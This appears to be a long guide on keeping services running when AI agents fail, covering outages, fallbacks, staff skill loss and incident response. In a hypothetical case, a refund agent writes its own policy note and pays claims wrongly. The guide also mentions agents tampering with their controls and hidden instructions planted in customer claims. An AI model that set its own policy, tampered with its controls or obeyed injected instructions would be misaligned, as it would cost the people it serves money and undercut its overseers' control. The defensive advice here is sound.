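On 12 November 2026, many people lost access to their Microsoft 365 email. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 on 13 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and a problem involving AI agents as the cause.

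A software defect that Microsoft had introduced in July caused the outage. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that the defect was harmless until extra traffic from Teams reached the affected servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was offline. As servers failed, Microsoft's systems sent their traffic to the remaining ones, and more than 80% stopped responding within two hours.

Microsoft could say when its servers were working again, but not which of its customers' transactions had gone through. Suppose a hospital's agent had emailed an order for gloves just before the outage. The supplier might have received the order and sent a confirmation that was stuck in a queue, or the order itself might have been stuck there. On 13 November, the agent could not have told which had happened just from having a working connection.

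Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that no email was lost, but knowing this would not have helped much either. Microsoft's systems held the messages and delivered them later, and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) adds that Microsoft extended the delivery retry period from 24 to 48 hours. This is the same problem as the slow request in Li's experiments, with a delay of up to two days. If an agent had waited an hour, found no confirmation and sent a second order, both orders could have arrived.

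Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes how some organisations coped. Incoming orders were delayed at England's NHS Supply Chain, which delivers medical goods, but its suppliers could use a separate portal and its staff could telephone customers. Those channels also let people check whether an order exists without waiting for email. In Hamilton, New Zealand, the city council kept its online counters closed until it had checked them, even though Microsoft was already restoring service.

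The outage also shows why agents should not all resume at once. As Microsoft brought servers back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they failed again, so engineers had to restore traffic gradually. A company with hundreds of agents could cause a similar surge if each one retried its unfinished work as soon as it reconnected. Restarting agents in small groups reduces the load and gives staff time to compare the first group's actions with the suppliers' records.

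Eurasia Review suggests a test that customers can ask a software vendor to run before they buy an agent. The vendor simulates a supplier that accepts an order but sends no confirmation. An employee confirms the order through another channel, and the vendor then reconnects the agent. The agent passes if the next shift can establish what happened and the supplier ends up with exactly one authorised order. Li's results suggest adding a second round in which the order reaches the supplier only after the agent has checked for it and found nothing.

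## What keeps a service running while its agent is off?

Work keeps arriving after an operator stops an agent. Suppose an electricity supplier uses an agent to settle billing cases, such as disputed meter readings, refunds and payment plans. While the agent is off, the supplier could switch to another model, let the agent recommend decisions without carrying them out, apply fixed rules, or give the cases to staff.

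### Four kinds of fallback

The entries below are rough expectations, not measurements.

| Fallback | Speed of the switch | Capacity | Quality lost | What must be kept ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Seconds if the harness can switch by itself, weeks if nobody has tried it | Close to the agent's, up to the second supplier's usage limits | Hard to predict, because the new model makes different mistakes | A second account, plus tested instructions, tools and safeguards |
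| An agent that only recommends | Minutes, to remove its power to act | As many cases as staff can review | Little if its judgement is sound | Reviewers, and permissions that can be removed separately |
| Fixed rules | Seconds | Very high for simple cases, none for the rest | Unusual cases wait or get a crude answer | Up-to-date rules and somewhere to send exceptions |
| Staff | Minutes if they are on duty, days if they have moved to other jobs | Low | Slower decisions, and more mistakes if they are out of practice | Trained people with working logins and recent practice |

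The best choice depends on why the agent is off. If its model supplier has an outage, the agent can't recommend anything either. If the agent is misjudging cases because the meter records are wrong, a second model or a set of rules will use the same records and probably make the same mistakes.

An agent that only recommends actions is a good fallback when the fault lies in carrying out decisions, such as paying refunds twice, but a poor one when the decisions may be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of doctors who use AI and found that their accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In one trial, bad advice misled even doctors who had been trained in how AI works.

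Fixed rules can replace a single step as well as the whole agent. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) gives the example of control software that switches to a stored copy when an agent's main data source fails. The developer chose this fallback beforehand, so the model doesn't have to generate one. But a stored copy may be out of date, so the electricity supplier could safely use one to look up an address but not to check whether a customer has paid.

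### How much work can a fallback absorb?

Suppose 5,000 cases arrive each day and the agent closes them all. The supplier has 20 trained staff who can each close 40 cases a day, or 800 in total. If they are the only fallback, the backlog grows by 4,200 cases each day the agent is off.

The next table compares this with three combinations. All the figures are invented. Rules can settle half of the cases, each staff member can review 120 recommendations a day, and the second model's supplier allows 4,000 cases a day.

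| Fallback | Cases closed per day | Added to the backlog per day | Backlog after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 800 | 4,200 | 12,600 |
| Agent recommends, staff decide | 2,400 | 2,600 | 7,800 |
| Fixed rules, with staff on the rest | 3,300 | 1,700 | 5,100 |
| Another model, with staff on the rest | 4,800 | 200 | 600 |

The backlog remains after the agent returns:

days to clear the backlog = backlog / (cases closed per day − new cases per day)

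If the restored agent can close 6,000 cases a day, it needs 12.6 days to clear a backlog of 12,600 while also handling new cases, or 7 days if the staff keep helping. An agent that can only keep up with new cases would never clear the backlog alone.

The supplier would need 125 staff to match the agent, which would defeat much of the purpose of having one. It would do better to handle urgent cases first. If 600 cases a day involve customers who could lose their electricity, 20 staff can close all of those and 200 others. If the agent normally identifies the urgent cases, the supplier needs a simple rule for identifying them without it, such as putting every account with a disconnection notice first.

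### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby argues that a fallback which a firm has documented but not resourced is not a control. Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. He accepts it only if the firm has enough staff for the work, and they can still do it without the AI and practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise he calls the fallback "fictional" and would treat the AI as irreplaceable, whatever the firm's register says. He wants firms that discover a fictional fallback to treat it as a serious finding.

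At the electricity supplier, the plan might still list 20 staff after 10 of them have left. If the other 10 are out of practice and close only 20 cases a day each, they can handle 200 cases a day instead of the planned 800. They would miss 400 of the 600 urgent cases every day.

Several plans may also rely on the same staff. Shelby describes a firm in which one model provider supports a customer-service assistant, internal tools and document checks for new customers. Losing any one might be manageable, but an outage at the provider stops them all. If each plan relies on the same 20 people, they can keep only one of the services running.

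### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why such staff may be unprepared. She looked mainly at industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers automated the work they understood and left people with whatever they couldn't automate, including emergencies.

People lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be skilled at running it. Emergencies make this worse because they call for unusual actions, which take more skill than normal work. Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge argued that people develop a working knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results, and that classroom instruction is a weak substitute.

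Operators also need time to understand what is happening. In plants with manual control, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Staff who take over 5,000 half-finished billing cases don't get that time, so their first hour will probably be slow.

She also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, while later generations would never acquire those skills. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Operators sometimes found ways to practise. At one plant, managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual.

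Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies and does not measure how fast skills decline. Some of it concerns physical control, such as the timing of an adjustment, which matters little in an office, but its points about knowledge and practice also apply to billing cases. In its guidance for companies that run agents, AWS now similarly warns that after a failure, people may no longer be skilled enough to do the agents' work.

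### Has anyone measured a loss of skill?

The most relevant studies come from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues that measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

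A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
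|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's rate following the removal. However, the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28.3% to about 23% is within the margin of error. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

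These doctors also kept doing the examination themselves while AI helped with one part of it. Staff whose agent closes every case get no practice, so the Norwegian result is only mildly reassuring for them.

Other studies look at learning or at short tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) let some participants use AI for the first 12 problems in a set on fractions. After losing the AI, these participants solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker ones may have asked more often.

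*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several more studies. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. Strömberg and colleagues studied 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. An earlier study by Karny and colleagues found no later loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer* cautions that the brief experiments don't establish lasting loss.

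Overall, the evidence that people learn less when AI does the work is stronger than the evidence that experts forget what they already know. This suggests that staff turnover may be the greatest risk to a manual fallback. Someone who settled bills for ten years before the service adopted the agent may need a refresher, but someone hired afterwards may never have learned the job.

### When several suppliers fail at once

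A second model protects the service only if that model stays up when the first one fails. On 3 September 2026, three large AI companies had overlapping outages. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

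| Service | Start | End | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| xAI's Grok | 6:30 | About 10:05 | An outage at its data centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17, followed by a second period of errors | A routing error |

It isn't clear whether the outages were connected. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, apologised to "compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents a whole data centre from the company for a reported $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Engadget notes that Anthropic hasn't said whether the Memphis outage affected Claude. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's outage to the routing error, though some people suggested that users switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded it. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping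 Service Outages* points out that separate failures at the same time can cause customers much the same trouble as a shared one.

Published uptime figures give a sense of how unusual this was. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports 99.64% over 90 days for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If their outages were independent, the expected time with both down would be:

0.36% × 0.6% × 129,600 minutes ≈ 2.8 minutes in 90 days

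During OpenAI's routing error alone, both suppliers had problems at the same time for 34 minutes, about as much overlap as would be expected in three years. One coincidence doesn't prove a common cause, and outages may cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes. Still, a company shouldn't assume that multiplying two suppliers' failure rates gives its real risk.

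Using several suppliers did not protect the coding tool Cursor. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says Cursor blamed its problems that day on Grok and Claude. Some users also reported problems with Gemini, but Google never confirmed a general outage, so companies that had prepared it as a fallback might have coped better.

Two models from the same supplier are even less independent. OpenAI (2026) describes an incident on 2 June that disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and one of its developer interfaces at the same time. Its servers also wrongly rejected Codex requests with the error code that normally means a customer is sending too many. A harness that followed the usual practice for that code would have waited and retried when it should have switched to its fallback.

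A second model from the same supplier can still help if the supplier withdraws only one of them. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its other models kept running, but several Claude models failed together in September.

Customers often can't see what their suppliers depend on. In one incident that BTW Media reported, OpenAI said it was working on a fix with a "downstream infrastructure provider" but did not name the provider. Two AI companies could rent from the same provider without their customers knowing.

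The UK's critical third parties regime is meant to address this risk in finance. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, PRA and FCA published the rules for designated suppliers in November 2024. Shelby wrote in July 2026 that commentators expected large AI and cloud companies to be designated. Regulators can look across the whole sector and may find a shared weakness that no single bank could see. But each bank still needs its own fallback for when a supplier fails.

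### Why another model is not a clean replacement

Shelby recommends putting models behind a common interface so that the harness can switch between suppliers without changing the request. The two suppliers' models may still respond differently to that request.

Developers adjust an agent's instructions until one model follows them reliably, but another model may interpret them differently. It may also misuse the agent's tools. For example, a refund tool might expect an amount in pence but have a vague description. The old model may have learned the right format from examples in its instructions, while the new one enters 45 for a £45 refund and the customer receives 45p.

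Safeguards also need adjusting for a replacement agent. The refund agent in the earlier example normally approved 40% of claims, and its slower circuit breaker tripped at 275 approvals out of 600 claims. A replacement that approved 45% would trip the breaker in about one period in three, even if every extra approval were correct. A weaker model may also need protections that the original didn't, since the weaker models in Li's tests were much more likely to repeat an action after a lost reply.

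Unfinished work is even harder to move to another model. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, analyst Johnny Yu says that, as far as he knows, a company can't simply transfer login credentials or the state of a conversation. The new model would have to start from the harness's log of completed and unresolved steps.

The electricity supplier can find many of these problems by continuously sending a small share of ordinary cases to the second model. At 2%, that is 100 cases a day. Staff can check the results, and the supplier learns quickly if an update to either model breaks something. It can also give the second model less authority at first, for example by capping the refunds it can pay at £50.

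### Testing a fallback with the agent switched off

A tabletop discussion can reveal that nobody knows who approves the switch, but the supplier has to turn the agent off to find out how many cases the staff will close. It can start by turning the agent off for one case in ten, which sends 500 cases a day to staff who can supposedly close 800. Turning the agent off completely for half a day would add about 2,100 cases to the backlog, which the agent and staff together could clear in a little over a day.

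The exercise should measure at least:

- how long the switch takes, including finding people and getting them logged in
- how many cases each person closes, especially in the first hour
- how many decisions are wrong, compared with a record from before the agent took over
- how long the backlog takes to clear

Staff also need access that doesn't depend on whatever has failed. According to ITPro's article, agents rely on identity systems, the software that checks who may log in. If staff log in through the same system, an outage stops both the agent and the people covering for it.

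Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The supplier could do something similar by giving each of its 20 staff one day of casework every two weeks. Two people would then settle cases on any working day. They would close about 80, or 1.6% of the total, and everyone would stay in practice.

Where that isn't possible, she recommended simulators but warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. A trainer can at least include a problem the staff don't expect, such as a batch of meter readings in the wrong unit. This matters because a planned exercise usually takes place on a quiet day with correct records, while a real failure may happen on a busy day with incorrect ones.

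The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is a useful model for such an exercise because it compared the same doctors before, during and after their use of AI. On average, they found growths about as often after losing the AI as before they had it. But they saw patients one at a time, so the trial couldn't show how they would cope with six times their normal workload.

Before a company automates a job, it can record how quickly and accurately its staff do it. That baseline is very hard to reconstruct once the agent has taken over. Without it, an exercise can show how well staff perform but not how much skill they have lost.

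## How should an incident be handled from alarm to restart?

The payments company in the earlier example has an agent that decides 50 refund claims an hour. The company tolerates at most 100 wrong refunds from a single fault, and its staff check about three decisions an hour. Suppose that at 9:00 one Tuesday the agent starts paying ten claims an hour that it should refuse. Nobody has attacked it, and when staff later resubmit one of those claims, the agent usually refuses it.

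NIST's SP 800-61 is the standard guide to handling incidents. The previous edition described a cycle of preparation, detection, containment and recovery, and review. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), instead organises its advice under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and recommends sharing lessons as soon as they emerge rather than after recovery. It leaves out detailed procedures because they vary too much between organisations.

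Guidance written for AI incidents supplies some of that detail, but much of it keeps the older phases. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, has five sequential phases based on the earlier guide. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, maps its advice to the new functions but still arranges the work in the old phases.

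### Does a wrong refund count as an incident?

Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from US federal law: an event that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates a law or a security or acceptable-use policy. All seven of their examples involve an attacker. The refund agent had authority to pay, so a security team that applies this definition strictly might close the case as a business error.

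Guidance on AI tends to define incidents more broadly. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides from Google's trust and safety team, separates cybersecurity incidents from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) distinguishes between attacks on AI, misuse of AI and AI malfunctions. It also quotes the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from the software security organisation OWASP, which found no widely accepted definition of an AI incident. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) fits the refund case best because it extends existing incident response to AI malfunctions and specifically mentions losses from agents' automated transactions.

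The payments company can avoid the argument by writing its own definition of an incident in advance. For example, the definition could include any fault that may have led to ten or more wrong refunds, whatever caused the fault.

### Who decides what?

The table shows one way to divide up the decisions. The times and job titles are invented.

| Step | Decision | Who makes it | What must already be in place |
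|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, 12:20 | Whether to raise the alarm | The clerk who finds a second wrong refund | Random checks, a written threshold and a number to call |
| Triage, 12:25 | Whether this is an incident, and how urgent | The incident lead on duty | Criteria that don't require an attacker |
| Containment, 12:40 | Which powers to remove | The incident lead, with an engineer to carry it out | A refund permission that the engineer can remove separately, and staff for urgent claims |
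| Evidence, from 12:40 | What to copy before anyone changes it | The engineer, with legal advice on personal data | Logs that the agent can't alter, and rules on how long to keep them |
| Removing the cause | Which explanation is good enough to act on | The agent's technical owner | Saved inputs and a test copy that can't pay anyone |
| Recovery | Which refunds to reverse and which to write off | The head of refunds, with legal advice | Access to the bank's records |
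| Restart | When to return each power | The head of refunds | Written criteria, and staff to review a trial |
| Review | What to change, and by when | The incident lead, with everyone who took part | A timeline that someone kept during the incident |

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests a similar division. In its sample matrix, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer is responsible for doing it, and legal staff are accountable for external communications. Nelson and colleagues leave more to the organisation, but note that senior leaders may reserve decisions such as shutting down a critical service. If leaders at the payments company do so, one of them needs to be reachable at night, because the agent could pay another 80 wrong refunds during an eight-hour wait.

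### Detection and triage

Staff check three decisions an hour and one in five is wrong, so they find a wrong refund about every 100 minutes. They would typically find the first at 10:40 and the second at 12:20. The company waits for the second because ordinary mistakes turn up several times a week. Its hourly circuit breaker would probably not have tripped by then, because approvals have risen only from about 20 to 30 an hour, below the threshold of 35.

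An alarm is only a reason to investigate. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook for investigators treats a flag for a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safeguards) as a potential signal rather than a confirmed attack. The playbook also warns that heavy users and automated tests can produce unusual volumes of activity.

The incident lead can test the alarm by reviewing ten more paid refunds. If the fault is real, a third of them should be wrong, so there is about a 90% chance of finding at least two. If the agent is working normally, that chance is about 2%. The review takes perhaps 15 minutes, during which a real fault would cause two or three more wrong refunds.

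The lead then sets a priority. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how critical the system is, the effect on operations and data, how far the activity has progressed, who the attacker is and how easily the organisation can recover. An incident involving an AI agent may have no attacker. In *Incident response for AI*, Microsoft adds that severity depends heavily on who is affected and how, and that incidents without a suitable category end up under "other".

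There is no attacker, but at 12:25 nobody knows that yet. Customers might have put hidden instructions in their claims, which would require different work, such as searching for linked accounts and possibly calling the police. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists signs an investigator can look for, including commands in text that should contain only data and unexpected changes to documents the agent retrieves. The lead should keep both explanations open, since finding no hidden instructions in ten claims doesn't rule out an attack.

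### Stopping quickly without losing the evidence

The guidance conflicts on whether containment should come next. Microsoft puts containment ahead of investigation but recommends starting the investigation in parallel. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies first. It also suggests containing agents with memory by resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which could destroy the best evidence if nobody has copied it.

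The cost of waiting depends on how fast the harm grows. If the average wrong refund is £60, taking ten minutes to make copies before stopping the refund agent costs about £100. At the marketplace in the earlier example, where a fault cost $20,000 a minute, the same delay would cost $200,000.

The payments company can avoid most of the conflict by starting with a measure that leaves the agent's own state intact:

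1. The engineer removes the agent's permission to pay refunds, at the payment system.
2. The engineer pauses the harness straight afterwards. An agent that keeps running may retry, look for another route or fill its memory with notes about a broken refund tool.
3. The engineer turns off automatic deletion of logs and copies the evidence to a separate system.
4. Only then does anyone end the runs, reset the memory or install a fix.

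This order suits a fault that only misdirects refunds. If the agent might be tampering with its controls, or might have access the company doesn't know about, the engineer should end the run at once and accept losing some evidence. The loss will be small if the harness has been sending its logs to a separate system.

Nelson and colleagues discuss another reason to delay containment, to learn more about an attacker by watching them in a sandbox. They warn that the attacker may use the extra time to reach other systems. When there is no attacker, engineers have little reason to delay containment to learn more, because they can study a copy of the agent with simulated payments.

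They also suggest setting a time limit for each containment measure. An emergency workaround might expire within hours and a temporary one within two weeks. Without an expiry date and an owner, a hurried restriction can stay in place after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

#### What to save

| Evidence | What it helps establish | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions, customer messages and raw model outputs | What the model received and produced | Running the model again may give a different output |
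| Tool requests, replies and errors, with times and run numbers | What the agent attempted | The harness deletes old logs or records only successes |
| The agent's memory and the documents it retrieved | What information it was using | The agent overwrites a note, or a web page changes |
| A list of its permissions and credentials | What else it could have done | Engineers change them during containment |
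| Model version and settings, harness code and tool descriptions | Which system made the decision | The provider replaces the model under the same name |
| Records from the bank and other outside services | What took effect | The other company deletes them |
| A log of the responders' own actions | Which later changes came from people | Nobody writes them down |

Most of these items are on the Coalition for Secure AI's list of what to log. The coalition also suggests copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A company that uses a model through a provider can't do that, so it should record the exact version and ask the provider to keep that version available.

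Companies often have good reasons not to keep all this. Microsoft points out that AI systems typically log little, delete records early and anonymise inputs to protect privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence. The payments company might keep full records for 30 days, let only a few people read them and then delete the personal details. It has to decide this before an incident, because it can't create the missing records afterwards.

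Investigators also need to know that nobody, including the agent, has altered the logs. One method is to store with each entry a fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If an entry is changed later, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored with the next one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little reporting of this kind of protection. Their collection isn't exhaustive, so better systems may exist.

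### Establishing what the agent did

Microsoft (2026) lists the basic questions for an investigation: which agents were running, how their owners had configured them, what data they could access, and whether they used that access as expected. For the refund agent, the investigator also needs a complete list of payments.

The best starting point is the bank's record of everything paid under the agent's credential, because it shows what took effect. Suppose the bank lists 112 refunds between 9:00 and 12:40, but the harness has confirmations for only 110. Matching the reference numbers shows that the other two are repeats of payments whose replies got lost. The agent's own account comes last and serves only as a hint about where to look.

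The investigator then has to find out when the fault began. Staff can review every decision, hour by hour, working backwards from the alarm until the errors stop. If the fault at its full rate makes one decision in five wrong, only about one hour in 70,000 would have 50 decisions and no errors. So if all 50 decisions between 8:00 and 9:00 are correct, the fault had almost certainly not reached that rate. A milder version could still have been present, because with 6% of decisions wrong, about one hour in 22 would look clean.

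Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for other affected systems can let an incident continue elsewhere. If a second agent uses the same memory or model version, the company should check that agent's work too. Staff should also review the claims that the refund agent refused, because customers rarely complain about overpayments and may take days to complain about refusals.

### Finding a cause when the fault won't repeat

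For ordinary software, an engineer repeats the input that caused the failure, finds and fixes the defect, then runs the same input again. Microsoft notes that this doesn't work for AI systems because their outputs are probabilistic. In the refund case, the engineer resubmits one wrongly paid claim ten times and the agent pays it two of those times, so one correct refusal would have proved very little.

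Suppose the logs show two recent changes. The model provider released a new version on Monday evening. At 9:00 on Tuesday, after one merchant agreed to refund late deliveries without proof, the agent saved a note that refunds for late deliveries need no proof, without naming the merchant.

The logs show that the agent read this note before each wrong refund, but Wang and colleagues distinguish between recording that one step followed another and showing that it influenced or justified the result. To test for influence, the engineer runs 200 saved claims through a copy of the agent in each of four set-ups. The copy receives the same tool replies as on Tuesday and can't pay anyone. The table gives invented results for the share of wrong decisions:

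| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Old model version | 1% | 2% |
| New model version | 1% | 20% |

Neither change explains the fault alone. The note usually had no effect on the old model version, and the new version makes few mistakes without it. Microsoft notes that problematic behaviour can come from several interacting factors like this, and that an investigation may not isolate a single defect.

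The company can delete the note immediately. It could also return to the old model version, but that would work only until the provider retires it. A more lasting fix is to stop the agent from writing its own policy, for example by having a person approve any note that changes which claims qualify.

If no set-up reproduces the fault, the company can still limit its effects. For example, a line of code could reject any late-delivery refund request without proof attached, unless the merchant is on an approved list. This blocks the wrong payments whatever makes the model request them. It won't block a different mistake with the same cause, so the company should restore only some of the agent's permissions if it can't explain the fault.

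Microsoft divides this work into stages with rough time limits. Responders reduce the active harm within the first hour, then look for related cases and extend the protections over the next 24 hours. After that, they take as long as they need to fix the source of the harm. For the refund agent, that means removing its payment permission, checking other agents and claims, and then changing how the agent uses memory.

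### Recovery and restart

By 12:40 the agent had paid about 37 claims it should have refused, worth roughly £2,200. The company could ask for the money back, but customers who claimed honestly may be angry, and the staff time may cost more than the refunds. The head of refunds might reverse the two duplicate payments, pursue a few large sums and write off the rest. Staff should record the outcome of every affected claim so that nobody corrects the same refund twice.

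Nelson and colleagues recommend checking restored systems before they return to service, confirming with their owners that they work and declaring the end of recovery according to set criteria. The Coalition for Secure AI adds a phased return with approvals at key stages. For the refund agent, the criteria could be:

- Engineers have removed the cause, or code outside the model now blocks its effects.
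- The company's records match the bank's, and someone is responsible for each unresolved refund.
- Staff have tested that they can still remove the payment permission within minutes.
- A new check would have detected Tuesday's fault sooner.
- The head of refunds, who did not build the correction, has approved the restart in writing.

The agent should then get its powers back gradually:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What staff do |
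|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide saved claims with simulated payments | Compare the results with the correct decisions |
| 2 | Recommend decisions on new claims | Decide first, then look at the recommendation |
| 3 | Decide 10% of claims and pay refunds up to £50 | Review every decision |
| 4 | Decide half of all claims, with a higher limit | Check 12% of decisions |
| 5 | Decide all claims | Check 12% for two more weeks, then return to 6% |

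In stage 2, staff decide first because a wrong recommendation could influence them.

Stage 3 needs a pass mark. At 10% of traffic, the agent decides five claims an hour, so a trial of 300 claims takes two and a half days. About three wrong decisions are normal, since the agent gets 1% wrong even on a good day. If the company accepts up to six, the chance of passing depends on the true error rate:

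| True share of wrong decisions | Chance of passing the trial |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 3% | 20% |
| 5% | under 1% |
| 20% | practically zero |

The trial would easily catch a return of Tuesday's fault but could miss a smaller problem. It could also miss a fault that affects only one kind of claim, so the company should make sure the 300 include plenty of late deliveries. Microsoft recommends a period of close monitoring after every stage of a correction because a single successful test doesn't show how a model will behave under other conditions.

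The whole restart could take a week or more, so staff will need to decide many claims themselves in the meantime. Microsoft warns that exhaustion affects responders' judgement in long incidents and recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers.

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests holding the review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident, without blaming individuals, and giving each improvement an owner and a deadline. Urgent lessons should be shared sooner. If another team's agent can also write its own policy notes, that team needs to know on Tuesday. The review can then cover less urgent questions, such as why it took three hours and 20 minutes to raise the alarm. The company should also add the 37 wrongly paid claims to the tests it runs before accepting a new model version.

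### When does the company have to tell a regulator?

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says three EU laws may require an incident report. Article 73 of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems when those systems are involved in a serious incident. NIS2, a cybersecurity law, can apply when an incident affects essential services, and DORA covers financial firms when an incident affects their ICT systems.

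The DORA and AI Act deadlines below come from the rules as the EU first adopted them. A firm's lawyers should check them against the current texts, especially because the EU changed the AI Act's timetable in 2026 and Article 73 may not yet apply in practice to every high-risk system.

| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, major incidents | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | An intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one |
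| AI Act, Article 73 | Within 15 days of becoming aware, or 10 days after a death, or 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A complete report may follow an incomplete first one |

Suppose the payments company has an EU subsidiary that suffers the same fault on a much larger scale. The subsidiary becomes aware of the incident at 12:20 on Tuesday and classifies it as major at 15:00. The first report is due by 19:00, long before anyone knows the cause. Someone must therefore be ready to write a report that separates what the company knows from what it suspects.

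The actual incident, with 37 wrong refunds, would probably not count as major under DORA. Article 73 probably wouldn't apply either, because deciding refund claims is unlikely to make an agent a high-risk system. If it did apply, the original text would require the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. The company should therefore get legal advice before it deletes the note, but it needs to remove the payment permission immediately.

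### Can an agent handle its own incidents?

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, ICML 2026) automates part of this process. A developer writes rules that each name a tool, describe an incident in ordinary language and specify a repair. After using the named tool, the agent checks whether the incident has occurred. If so, it carries out the repair, abandons the task and writes a new rule, called a guardrail, to block similar plans. For example, if an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it deletes the copy, checks for others and writes a guardrail against such copying.

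The researchers tested three types of agent, all running on GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, another handled objects in a simulated home, and the third used a web browser. The percentages below are shares of all the incidents that occurred, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Prevented from recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 96% | All 122 that were repairable | 94% |
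| Simulated home | 250 | 143 | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 94% | 91% | 91% |

The repair rate for code is inflated because it excludes nearly four-fifths of those incidents, which the researchers considered irreversible. They assessed the results by hand, and at least one count is puzzling. For one type of programming mistake, they report 25 successful guardrails but only 19 detected incidents, although the agent writes a guardrail only after detecting an incident.

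Checking also made harmless tasks take 44% longer in the simulated home and 40% longer in the browser. When an incident occurred, the agents needed 7 to 12 seconds on average to detect it, 11 to 26 seconds to respond and another 36 to 94 seconds to write a guardrail.

None of the 85 harmless tasks in the home and browser tests caused a false alarm. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be about 3.5%, or around 42 false alarms a day for an agent that decides 1,200 claims a day. The browser agent also completed only 8 of its 35 harmless tasks, so many runs may have ended before reaching the steps most likely to cause a false alarm.

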